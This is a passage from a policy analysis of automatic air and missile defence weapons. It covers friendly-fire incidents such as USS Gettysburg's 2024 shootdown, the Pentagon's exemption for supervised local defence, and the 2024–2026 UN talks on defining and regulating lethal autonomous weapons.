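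*Gettysburg* had equipment that should have prevented this, but it was working badly. Its data link, which shares aircraft positions between units, kept dropping out. Its IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the sailors on duty did not know it was not working. The crew had also reduced their radar coverage until shortly before the launches so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble.

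The Navy's investigators also criticised how the ships worked together. *Gettysburg* was in charge of the group's air defence but had sailed with the group for only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning the American attack on the Houthis a few hours earlier. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a voice on the radio telling the ship to stop shooting at friendly aircraft. For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the officer running the watch gave no order to stop or hold fire. The crew targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

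The investigators held the captain responsible because the information available to the ship as a whole did not justify his decision to shoot. The Navy relieved him about a month later. The War Zone does not name the mode Aegis was in, but the investigators treated the launches as the captain's decision rather than the computer's.

Two Navy officers, however, described problems that went beyond one man's mistake. One told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships as well, and the other that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. More than 30 Navy warships had taken part in the sustained fighting, and some of their crews were presumably relying on software with the same weaknesses.

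### Iron Dome

In March 2018, Israel's Iron Dome launched about 20 interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza that it had mistaken for rockets. The Israeli military said the system had been too sensitive. In May 2021, during another round of fighting, Iron Dome shot down one of Israel's own drones. Neither error killed anyone. The system's landing prediction is little help in such cases because it is based on the assumption that the object is a rocket.

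### Who made the mistake

The table sorts the five accidents on ships and over Tehran by what mainly went wrong.

| Main source of the error | Case | Mode | Who decided to fire | What went wrong | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine classification | USS *Missouri*, 1991 | Phalanx in automatic mode | The gun's computer | It locked on to chaff | 0 |
| Human reading of correct data | Iran Air 655, 1988 | Launch on the captain's order; active Aegis rules secret | The captain | The crew reported a climbing airliner as a descending fighter | 290 |
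| Human order without a check | *Yūgiri*, 1996 | Not named | The gunnery officer | He ordered fire before anyone confirmed the aircraft's position | 0 |
| Coordination and set-up | Flight 752, 2020 | Launch by the operator | The operator, without permission | The radar was misaligned and the battery was cut off | 176 |
| Coordination and faulty equipment | USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Not named | The captain | The crew took jets for missiles | 0 |

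The categories overlap. *Gettysburg*'s captain both lacked information and misjudged the situation, and the crew of *Vincennes* did not benefit from what the crew of *Sides* had worked out. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 belong mainly in the first category, although people accepted the wrong labels. Someone inclined to blame equipment could also put Flight 655 there, because the IFF device and the displays contributed so much.

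A person decided to fire in both of the fatal accidents, so these cases are poor evidence against automation itself. They also do not show that people are worse than computers, because the circumstances differed. Each fatal mistake involved an airliner carrying well over a hundred people, while the automatic gun in the *Missouri* case had a short range and fired near a few ships. People also tend to switch automatic modes on when they expect missiles and few harmless aircraft.

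The materiel condition would not have prevented any of the five incidents. The crews believed they were firing at a fighter, a towed target or an incoming missile, and *Jarrett*'s gun did fire at an object with nobody inside. A more useful condition would be that nothing with people aboard could produce the same measurements as the intended target in that place. Few aircraft on the open ocean resemble a sea-skimming missile, but jets returning to an aircraft carrier fly low and straight towards the ships, much as a missile would. Schiff's bill is close to this, but only for engagement zones that include dense populations or essential civilian infrastructure.

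### Mistakes by pilots in 2026

Fighter pilots have also shot down friendly aircraft in the current war with Iran, with no automatic defence system involved. On 2 March 2026, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". That phrase suggests missile batteries, but Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* points out that the command had not specified whether the weapons came from the ground or the air. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a press report, based on three people familiar with the initial findings, that a single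 Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit all three jets.

On 4 December an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, just after Iran had launched drones and missiles at shipping and American forces in the area. Central Command's preliminary explanation was "incorrect targeting" (Pitas and Lang 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The pilot ejected and was in good condition, and a full investigation was under way (Toropin 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

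These losses are a useful comparison because a pilot can sometimes see the other aircraft, which a radar operator cannot. They suggest that replacing an automatic weapon with a human decision would reduce friendly fire less than one might hope. Both seem to fail in a crowded sky where drones, missiles and jets arrive together. The comparison is loose because it is not public how much the pilots relied on their own radar and IFF, or on instructions from controllers.

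### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

To calculate how often automatic defences hit the wrong target, a researcher would need to know how many times they fired, how many of those shots were mistakes, and what mode the crew were using. To compare that risk with the risk from human decisions, they would also need to know how many harmless aircraft each system tracked without firing. Armed forces publish very little of this information.

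Mistaken shots that miss are especially easy to overlook. The public knows about the second jet that *Gettysburg* fired at, and the third that its crew targeted, because the loss of the first led to an inquiry. If the first interceptor had also missed, there might have been no public inquiry. When the Navy released its findings almost a year later, it withheld the names of those responsible and any punishments. We don't know how common such near misses are.

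On 6 December 2026 Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, announced that the department would replace "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting" for attacks by friendly units on US or allied forces. Anyone searching official records for such accidents will now have to look for both phrases. Journalists' lists cannot replace those records. In *Iran war*, Abraham (2026) counts at least four American jets lost to friendly fire in this war. The article's timeline goes back to 1991 but has no entry for the fighting with Iran in 2025, which could mean that no such accident happened or that none became public.

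The *Vincennes* inquiry includes a few of the missing figures. Between 2 June and 2 July 1988, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft or other contacts by radio, and only two of these were commercial flights. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area each week, so ships challenged roughly one in 2,000. This apparently excellent record covers the month that ended the day before *Vincennes* shot down an airliner.

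A long period without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each harmless aircraft independently has a chance *p* of drawing a mistaken shot, the probability that *N* of them pass safely is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which stays above 5% as long as *p* is below about 3/*N*. After 1,000 safe passes, the true risk could therefore still plausibly be as high as one in 330. To show with the same confidence that the risk is below one in 100,000, a navy would need about 300,000 safe passes, or nearly six years of all commercial traffic over the Gulf at the 1988 rate. Any change to the software, the settings or the ship's position would make the earlier passes less relevant.

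Exercises could supply some of the missing information. Fogarty proposed in 1988 that the Navy fly some of the target drones in live missile exercises on airliner routes, with civilian IFF codes, close to simulated enemies. A navy that did this often enough would learn what proportion of harmless targets its crews and automatic modes shot down, and could publish that figure without revealing the settings of those modes.

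### Harm to people on the ground

An interceptor can hit the right missile and still kill someone, because the fragments keep moving. If it breaks up a missile flying level at 3,000 metres and 300 metres a second, the fragments take about 25 seconds to fall and, without air resistance, would land more than 7 kilometres further on. Air resistance shortens this distance considerably, especially for light pieces, but a heavy engine or an unexploded warhead may still travel far. Where the fragments land hardly matters over the open sea, but over a city it can determine who is killed.

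Shells and interceptors that miss can also endanger people where they land. The shells that hit *Missouri* had been aimed at chaff. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* lists a Phalanx accident among Gulf War incidents involving depleted uranium, a dense metal used in armour-piercing ammunition. The land version of Phalanx fires shells designed to destroy themselves in flight, which reduces but does not remove the danger to people below. The interceptor that narrowly missed the second F/A-18 fell into the Red Sea, but it might have fallen on a street if the ship had been defending a port.

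The materiel condition does not cover people hit by falling debris, because nobody targets them. The law of war still requires commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians, and letting a missile through may well kill more people than shooting it down. But no senior official has to confirm, before an exempt weapon is fielded, that its developers have considered where the debris will fall.

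## Local defence: where defending ends

The last condition of the US exemption is that the defence be local. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) leaves "local" undefined. Senator Gillibrand's bill comes closest to a definition, with its specified area or asset and its approved period. Building on that wording, a defence is local if it has all of these features:

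- **A defended point or platform.** Someone can name the ship, vehicle or base that the attacker would hit if the weapon held fire.
- **A bounded area.** The weapon fires automatically only at objects that are heading for that point and are inside a fixed zone around it.
- **A period of operation.** An officer switches automatic fire on for a stated time and has to decide again when the time runs out.

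The zone needs to be larger against faster missiles. To hit a missile at least a distance *d* away, a ship must launch its interceptor by the time the missile is *d*(1 + *u*/*w*) away, where *u* is the missile's speed and *w* the interceptor's. With *d* at 5 kilometres and *w* at 900 metres a second, the ship from the earlier time budget must launch its first interceptor early enough to allow a three-second check and a second shot. That means launching when the missile is about 10 kilometres away if it flies at 300 metres a second, or about 25 kilometres away if it flies at 900.

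A zone with a radius much larger than 25 kilometres is hard to justify, because automatic fire becomes less necessary and more dangerous to bystanders as the distance grows. The Russian S-400 can reach out to 250 kilometres. A circle of that radius has a hundred times the area of one with a 25-kilometre radius, so it would contain a hundred times as many harmless aircraft if they were spread evenly. A jet at its outer edge, flying at 250 metres a second, would need almost 17 minutes to arrive.

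Area defence protects a region, such as a port and the towns around it. National missile defence protects a whole country. In both cases the defended area is so large that almost anything flying towards it could count as an attacker, so limiting targets to those "heading for that point" excludes very little.

"Defensive" can also describe a war's purpose, but that is separate from whether a weapon is a local defence. A state fighting in self-defence still carries out attacks, and its bombers are not local defences. An invading army can defend its own camps, as the Patriot batteries in Iraq did in 2003. The law on the conduct of war binds both sides equally, so a gun's status should not depend on who started the fighting.

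### Hard cases

A Phalanx on a warship at sea easily counts as local defence. The ship is the defended point, and the gun reaches only about 5 kilometres. Its period of operation is less clearly limited, because the directive does not require the captain to set an end time. If the gun stays in automatic mode after the ship reaches a friendly harbour, it still has a defended point and a limited zone, but nobody has decided that it still needs to be on.

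The same gun at a base inside another country is also a local defence. Whether the host agreed to the base, or whether the war is lawful, does not change what the gun protects. Its surroundings matter, though, because a ship's zone lies over water, while a base's zone may lie over somebody else's town and flight paths. The commander should therefore block the gun from firing in directions where its shells would fall on houses.

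Whether Aegis or Patriot is defending locally depends on the shot. A destroyer that fires at a missile closing on a nearby aircraft carrier is defending a named point. A fighter 150 kilometres away, flying at 250 metres a second, is ten minutes from the ship, so automatic fire at it would be neither local nor a response to a time-critical attack. The fighter may carry missiles with a range of 150 kilometres, which is a good reason to shoot before it launches them, but a person has ample time to give the order.

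Active protection systems on armoured vehicles have the smallest zone. An anti-tank rocket fired from 150 metres away at 300 metres a second arrives in half a second, and the system destroys it close to the vehicle, so the defence is plainly local. The short range keeps distant aircraft safe, but soldiers often walk beside tanks, and the blast and fragments can hit them or civilians in a narrow street. Since nobody can supervise the shot, the crew's decision is whether to turn the system off while soldiers are close by and accept the risk from rockets.

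South Korea's sentry gun, the SGR-A1, shows that a defence can be local and still fall outside the exemption. Samsung Techwin developed it in the 2000s for the border with North Korea. It detects people with cameras and heat sensors and is armed with a machine gun. Accounts differ on whether it can fire by itself; the manufacturer said that a soldier had to approve. If a soldier approves every shot, the gun is semi-autonomous and needs no exemption. If it fires by itself at people, it fails the condition that targets be materiel, even though it protects a fixed post in a bounded strip of land. It would usually fail the condition on time too, since a person a kilometre away would take about eleven minutes to walk to the post. Unlike a missile, a person may also be defecting or trying to surrender.

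Israel's Harpy fails for almost the opposite reason. It has no defended point. Its targets are radars, which are equipment, and its operators can limit its search to one area and the nine hours it can stay in the air. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition and dates the capability to the early 1990s. Destroying radars that guide missiles may protect friendly aircraft, but if that counted as defence, so would every attack on an enemy weapon. Limits on time and area do not show that the Harpy is defensive either, because the directive requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to finish their engagements within the time and area that commanders intend.

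A weapon that destroys a missile launcher before it fires also falls outside local defence, because there is no attack yet to intercept. The launcher may be moving or in a village, and it probably has a crew beside it. Firing back after the first shot falls outside local defence too. A radar can trace a shell back to the gun that fired it, and destroying that gun may well prevent the next salvo, but the return fire lands on a distant place with people in it.

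### Interceptor drones and turrets in Ukraine

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with long-range Shahed-type propeller drones, which fly at about 50 metres a second. Ukraine shoots many of them down with cheap interceptor drones. Usually a pilot steers the interceptor by video until it is near the target, and some models then lock on and fly the last stretch alone. These models are semi-autonomous, because the pilot chose the target.

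More autonomy is technically possible. Just Security describes a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that can reportedly select and strike targets without an operator, and Ukrainian drones that kept flying towards Russian airfields after losing their radio link in June 2025. Similar software could guide an interceptor. Ukrainian developers have also built automatic machine-gun turrets, and said one of them, Sky Sentinel, needed almost no human help to aim and fire. How often crews use it this way is not public.

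A turret beside a power station defends a local area against equipment, much like Phalanx, but its targets are slower. A Shahed 2 kilometres away takes 40 seconds to reach the turret, long enough for a soldier to approve a burst against one drone.

Large raids are harder. Suppose that 60 drones reach a city over ten minutes and that a pilot needs five minutes for each interception. Each pilot can stop two, so the city needs 30 pilots. If it has only ten, 40 drones get through unless the interceptors do more of the work on their own. This is a saturation attack by any reasonable reading, but the city is short of trained pilots rather than time. A government can reduce that shortage by training more people, whereas extra people would not help a navy stop a missile that is six seconds away.

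Interceptor drones also make it harder to say where the defended zone ends, because they leave the place they defend. One that pursues a drone away from the city and across the front line is now hunting, though its software and target are the same. To remain a local defence, an interceptor would need software that turns it back at a set boundary.

### Counter-drone rules at American bases

Until December 2025, commanders of US bases at home could act against a drone only inside the fence. *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*, a statement from the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said that new guidance had removed this limit. The guidance also treats unauthorised surveillance of a protected site as a threat in itself. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond ‘fence line’* (2026) reports that the guidance sets no new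 outer limit, though an Army spokesperson said that commanders were expected to coordinate any action outside the fence. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* quotes a passage that extends protection to "mobile assets", so the protected zone can move.

These rules determine when a commander may shoot, and Directive 3000.09 determines when a weapon may do so by itself. The directive exempts from senior review supervised weapons that intercept *attempted attacks*, but a drone filming a runway is not attacking it. A base could lawfully bring the drone down on an officer's order, but an automatic gun meant for that job would need the review.

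Much domestic counter-drone work relies on jamming, though, and the directive's separate exemption for jamming does not require the defence to be local or supervised. An automatic jammer could therefore cover a wide area around a base without review by the three senior officials. The main risk is interference with other users of the airwaves, which is why the task force's director told Breaking Defense that commanders must check for effects on nearby airports.

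The wider zone has one clear advantage for human control, because it gives commanders "greater decision space", according to the Department of War's statement. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes two and a half minutes to cover three kilometres, so a base that starts its defence three kilometres further out has that much more time to decide. A commander with that extra time can hardly argue that the weapon must fire without human approval because there is no time.

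In autumn 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also sped up approvals. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 28 September that told reviewers to treat delays as operational risks and called for a single process to cut software security approvals from months to days or weeks. Vincent reports that a corrected version dated 5 November told senior officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The correction also dropped a line about coordinating a fielding review with a particular Pentagon lawyer.

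In Vincent's account, neither memo changes who decides to fire, but both matter because exempt weapons rely on the ordinary checks that Hegseth wants to speed up. An official who refuses a request now creates a record of risk, and Vincent mentions no equivalent record for an official who approves a faulty weapon. But the task force is to keep a shared store of hazard assessments, which could make the faster reviews better informed.

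### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the Trump administration's programme to defend the United States against missiles, would include interceptors in orbit. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September that it would prioritise defence against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on national leaders (Liang, 2026, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*). The first stage, due by 2028, is to connect existing defences, and the second, due by 2035, is to add newer technology. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the space-based interceptors, and flight tests are to begin in 2027.

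Parts of the first stage could be local. A battery that protects a command centre in Washington defends a specific point, and its zone can be bounded.

The orbital interceptors could not be local in any ordinary sense, because they would hit a missile above the enemy's launch site, thousands of kilometres from its target. The attack would certainly be time-critical, since they are meant to hit the missile while its engines are still burning, which lasts only a few minutes. The interceptors also circle the Earth, so at any moment most of them are out of reach of a given launch site. *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) cites an estimate of about 1,900 interceptors to keep an average of two within reach of every point on Earth. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that stopping ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together would take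 about 7,800 satellites.

Guetlein has said that the system's command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as the threat speeds up. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but object that this leaves open who decides that the threat has sped up, and which engagements the system must not carry out. They want rules written and rehearsed in advance, and point to Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning with no person involved. The comparison is limited because a false warning sends people to shelters for a few minutes, while a mistaken interception could destroy a rocket carrying satellites or astronauts, which climbs on a bright flame as a missile does.

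Under the 2023 directive, a space-based interceptor that fired without approval should need the senior review. The only clear reason is that the exemption covers "local" defence, a term the directive doesn't define. The interceptor could meet the other conditions, since the target is equipment, the attack is time-critical, an operator could be supervising, and the missile may be heading for a base with people in it. The exemption also allows "networked defense". A lawyer could therefore argue that the interceptor is exempt by disputing the meaning of "local".

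### Does an exception for defence widen?

Critics of defensive exceptions fear that these will expand. Officials can rewrite an exception's text, engineers can build weapons its drafters did not foresee, and commanders can go beyond it in practice. The evidence differs for these three kinds of expansion.

Between 2012 and 2023 the Pentagon added networked defence and the protection of uncrewed vehicles to the defensive uses exempt from senior review. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone specialist at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work" in the clause on uncrewed vehicles. His example was a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without any senior review.

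Breaking Defense also reads the clause on networked defence as letting a weapon fire after it has lost contact with a distant supervisor. That is doubtful, since the directive exempts only operator-supervised weapons, and an operator who cannot reach the weapon cannot stop it. But the text does not settle the point, whereas the 2012 rule on lost communications did so for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. Rewriting the rules can also narrow an exception, as Schiff's and Gillibrand's bills would.

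New technology has made the terms "local" and "regional" harder to apply, though it has not clearly made them unusable so far. Besides orbital interceptors, the difficult case is the network that links sensors and weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides what to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 marks 100 days of counter-drone operations*, which covers the counter-drone task force's work around Washington, says the task force aims to join sensors and weapons into one interoperable system. Each gun in such a network may defend one building while the software that assigns targets covers a region, so officials could call the system local or regional depending on which part they examined.

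Practice is the hardest to judge. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either no weapon had needed it, or exemptions and waivers had covered those that did. By 2023 the department was declining to discuss specific weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked it to make the reviews transparent and limit the waivers. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described a congressional watchdog's finding that AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. This is a reason for suspicion, but not evidence that anyone has used a defensive weapon beyond its exemption.

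Militaries sometimes use less autonomy than they are allowed, especially after an accident. After the shootdowns of 2003, the US Army restricted Patriot crews to manual engagement of aircraft. Just Security describes an American drone, the Altius, that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, though its operator still makes the final decision to strike.

### More places to defend

Supporters of wider rules correctly reply that the threat has grown. US bases reported 230 drone incursions in the year to September 2024 and about 420 in the following year, according to Breaking Defense. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The next month, an attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a post in Jordan, and nobody fired an interceptor. Cheap drones let an enemy reach depots, power stations and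 headquarters that once seemed safe.

This reply justifies defending more places, but it does not justify dropping any of the exception's conditions. If a thousand bases each have a supervised gun that fires only at incoming drones inside a small zone, the exception covers more weapons, and its conditions are as strict as before.

The American cases are also poor evidence for automatic fire. At Langley, the base detected the drones but could not establish their intent, and nobody had the authority to act. Air University reports that the Pentagon's inspector general also blamed "unclear and inconsistent policies" for leaving bases exposed. At Tower 22, the attacking drone arrived while a friendly one was returning, so an automatic gun might have shot down the wrong one, or both. Clearer authority and better identification would have helped in both places, and neither requires a weapon that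 fires without a person's approval. The large raids in Ukraine are much better evidence, because there can be more drones than the available crews can handle.

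## How existing systems were set aside in international talks

The Pentagon's four conditions bind no other government. In the international debate, automatic air and missile defence has been kept clear of strict rules in three ways. Some people define "autonomous weapon" so that the term does not cover a ship's defensive gun. Others accept that the gun is autonomous but permit it under conditions. Drafters can also leave such weapons unmentioned and let readers assume that the rules concern something else.

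### What the first campaigners wanted to ban

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012, the same month as the first Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. They called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, including any weapon with so little human supervision that humans are in effect out of the loop. They also discussed Phalanx, its land version and Iron Dome, which they called automatic weapons and a step towards full autonomy. They recommended further study of these systems rather than a ban.

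They thought weapons that defend a place and shoot at munitions were less dangerous to civilians. But they doubted that an operator who has only a few seconds and is inclined to trust the computer provides much supervision. That doubt fits poorly with their own definition, because an operator with five seconds to stop a Phalanx arguably provides the kind of supervision they considered too limited to count.

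In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter through the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asking for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They defined autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who meet preset criteria. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones fell outside the definition because people choose their targets.

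Phalanx in automatic mode fits that definition, so only the word "offensive", which the letter does not define, clearly keeps it out of the ban. The signatories feared an arms race in cheap, mass-produced machines for killing people, and a gun mounted on a warship is poorly suited to that purpose. But "offensive" would be hard to apply as a legal test, because an invading army also defends its own camps.

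### The Red Cross and objects that are military by nature

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, and restricting the rest. It proposes no special rule for defence. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) instead sorts weapons by what they shoot at.

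The law of war treats some objects as military by their nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Others become lawful targets only through their purpose, use or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time. An autonomous weapon sent to destroy the bus might arrive after it has gone back to carrying passengers. This risk is much lower with a missile in flight, which cannot return to civilian use. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to engage only objects that are military by nature. It would also ban any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the presence of a person or whose target profile represents a person.

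Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature permits ships' defensive guns, such as the Phalanx. The Harpy, which seeks out and attacks radars, would meet the same test, because a radar far behind the front is military by nature, as is a moving tank column. The ICRC relies on further limits, such as those on predictability and human control, to restrict such weapons.

The test may also be too strict for some defensive weapons. A Shahed attack drone is military by nature, but a shop-bought quadcopter carrying a grenade is arguably a military target only because of its use. A literal reading of the ICRC's rule would stop a base's automatic gun from firing at the quadcopter unless a person decided to fire. Many people would welcome that near an airport or a town, where other quadcopters may belong to hobbyists, but soldiers at an exposed outpost might not. The ICRC's reasoning also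 depends on the weapon having recognised its target correctly, as does the American materiel condition.

### Who wanted existing systems left out

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. From 2024 to 2026 a group of governmental experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on elements of a possible agreement.

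The group's drafts never named air defence as an exception, and whether it needed one depended on how they defined "lethal autonomous weapon system". In the July 2024 draft, which Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) reproduces, the term covered a weapon that can select and engage a target after activation. By December 2025, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the weapon had to be able to identify, select *and* engage a target without intervention by a human operator in those tasks. A weapon still falls in the category if a person sets its target parameters. The draft allows for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" in future.

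That clause postponed the question of existing systems, and several delegations returned to it when the group met for its last session on 31 August 2026. Czechia asked most directly for an exception. According to the United Nations' speech-recognition transcript, its delegate wanted to avoid a description that would automatically include defensive systems that work under strict time limits against incoming objects. The delegate listed air and missile defence, active protection systems for vehicles, and similar systems that protect civilians, critical infrastructure or armed forces.

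Like the American exemption, Czechia's wording refers to time, the kind of target and defence. But it does not mention a supervisor, and a system that protects "civilian populations" could cover an entire country. The delegate was describing a concern, not drafting a rule, but a negotiator who turned the statement into treaty language would have to decide whether to require a supervisor and limit the area covered.

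China argued that the talks should not cover weapons that have existed for a long time and that international law already regulates, according to the morning session in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). This would exclude Phalanx and Patriot, and presumably also the Harpy, an attack weapon that is several decades old. Armed forces keep updating old weapons, so a government could install new targeting software in an old launcher and claim that the weapon was not new.

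A dispute about the word "lethal" could also have led to existing missile defences being set aside. Russia wanted the description to cover only systems that kill people, because otherwise it would include attacks that damage only objects. China proposed systems designed to kill people. India preferred "designed to" over "can", but its delegate did not insist. These delegations argued mainly from the group's mandate, which concerns lethal weapons. But a gun designed to destroy missiles could have fallen outside the Russian or Chinese wording, even if it could also hit people.

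Other governments saw no need to exclude existing weapons at this stage. Italy suggested leaving any exclusions to later negotiations. France, Chile and Pakistan pointed out that the description only sets the scope of the discussion, so including a weapon does not mean banning it. This weakens the case for an exclusion considerably, since a government whose ships carry Phalanx loses little by calling the gun autonomous if the rules then permit it. A government may still worry that the label will lead to stricter rules later, which nobody can rule out.

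### How the group settled the scope

Robert in den Bosch proposed a compromise on the afternoon of 31 August. He added "lethal force" to the description, as the United States, India and others had asked. He kept a paragraph under which a lethal system stays in the category even when its users only damage objects or injure people. The proposal excluded a system if the people planning or carrying out an attack determine the specific target, or specific group of targets, and the moment of engagement.

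On the last day, before the group adopted its report, he stated for the record how the group should read it. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, whether a system belongs in the category depends on what it can do, not on its design purpose or main function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose and function. A "specific group" means one that the attackers have themselves picked out, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system finds the members, it remains in the category.

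On that reading, Phalanx in automatic mode is a lethal autonomous weapon system because it finds targets within a class and can bring down an aircraft with people inside. Its defensive purpose does not exempt it. The attempt to exclude defensive systems from the definition therefore failed in the expert group, at least for now.

Patriot is harder to classify. The exclusion seems to apply when a crew approves a shot at one track at a chosen moment, because the crew determines the target and the time of engagement, but it does not apply in automatic mode. Yet in den Bosch also said that capability is what matters, and a Patriot battery has the same capability in both modes. If the exclusion depends on the crew's conduct, a battery could enter and leave the category each time somebody changed the mode. If it depends on the equipment, the result is close to that of the American directive, which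 treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous.

Similarly, a ship's officer who approves fire on several missiles approaching together has chosen a specific group of targets and the moment to fire, so the engagement would arguably not need a defensive exception.

Türkiye reserved its position on self-defence, declaring that it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". It had earlier warned against rules that would hamper systems which must defend themselves when an enemy jams their communications. A drone that shoots back after losing contact with its operator has no supervisor, so Türkiye's reading goes further than the American exemption, which requires human supervision.

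### What the draft would ask of a defensive gun

The December 2025 draft bans weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and recommends restrictions on the others. Its most important requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also lists measures that states should take, which can be compared with the conditions in the US exemption.

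| Subject | US exemption for local defence | December 2025 UN draft | Phalanx in automatic mode at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The attack must be time-critical or a saturation attack | No such condition | Meets the US condition against sea-skimming missiles |
| Stopping the weapon | An operator supervises and can stop it | Timely deactivation, or self-destruct or similar mechanisms, or both | Meets both while a sailor is watching |
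| Targets | Materiel | Limits on types of target; military objects only | Meets both |
| Area | Local defence | Limits on area; a defined perimeter | Meets both |
| Duration and number of engagements | No limit | Limits on both | Depends on what the captain orders |
| Changes to the weapon's task | No condition | The system may not make significant changes without a person | Meets the UN measure, since its rules are fixed |

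The draft limits duration and the number of engagements more strictly than the American exemption does, which would give a captain a reason to switch the gun back to manual when the danger has passed. Its supervision requirement is looser, because the words "and/or" let a state rely on a mechanism in the weapon instead of a person who can stop it. A shell that destroys itself in flight would seem to satisfy that measure with nobody at the console, although the general requirement of human control would still apply.

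The larger difference is that the UN measures apply equally to attack and defence. A commander could meet most of them while sending a drone to destroy radars inside a defined area for two hours, with a limit of three strikes. The drafters gave defensive weapons no advantage, so they did not need to define defence. Leaving defence out has worked better in these measures than it does in a definition, because the conditions cover defensive weapons without naming them.

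The draft also recommends realistic testing and measures against automation bias, which address two causes of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 that the four American conditions do not cover. Under the draft, states would be asked to review changes to "existing" autonomous systems that significantly affect how those systems identify, select or engage targets, which suggests that the drafters expected it to cover some weapons already in service.

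These measures changed during 2026. The ICRC noted that the July draft required adequate predictability and reliability, and testing in varied conditions, but had dropped the limit on targets. The ICRC describes that limit as a restriction to objects that are military by nature, but the December wording was the broader "military objects". Without either version, the list would not specifically stop a state that followed the existing law of war from setting an automatic gun to fire at people. The ICRC wanted the restriction back, together with the ban on targeting people, so that the text would do more than repeat that law.

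### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The CCW's member states met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with it. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The meeting ended on 21 November with an agreement to develop rules within two years, which left open whether they will be binding.

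The decision's wording lost most of its force overnight. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, traces the changes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Delegates first discussed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. the text called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those terms, and an hour and a half later states had settled on the wording "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Julien Thöni, the Swiss chair, still called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks.

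Neither account mentions a decision on supervised defence. Negotiators can still change the experts' working description of autonomous weapons, which apparently covers Phalanx. Any government can now withhold its consent to get existing systems excluded or to block their exclusion. Meanwhile, each state applies its own policy.

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should consider talks outside the CCW. Such talks would not need the consent of Russia or the United States. But they might produce rules without the countries that operate many of the most advanced automatic defences, and participants would then have less reason to write an exception those countries could accept.

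### Bode and Watts on practice that nobody debated

In a February 2021 study for Drone Wars UK, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that the diplomatic talks began too late, because decades of air defence had already set a low standard for human control that no one had openly agreed to.

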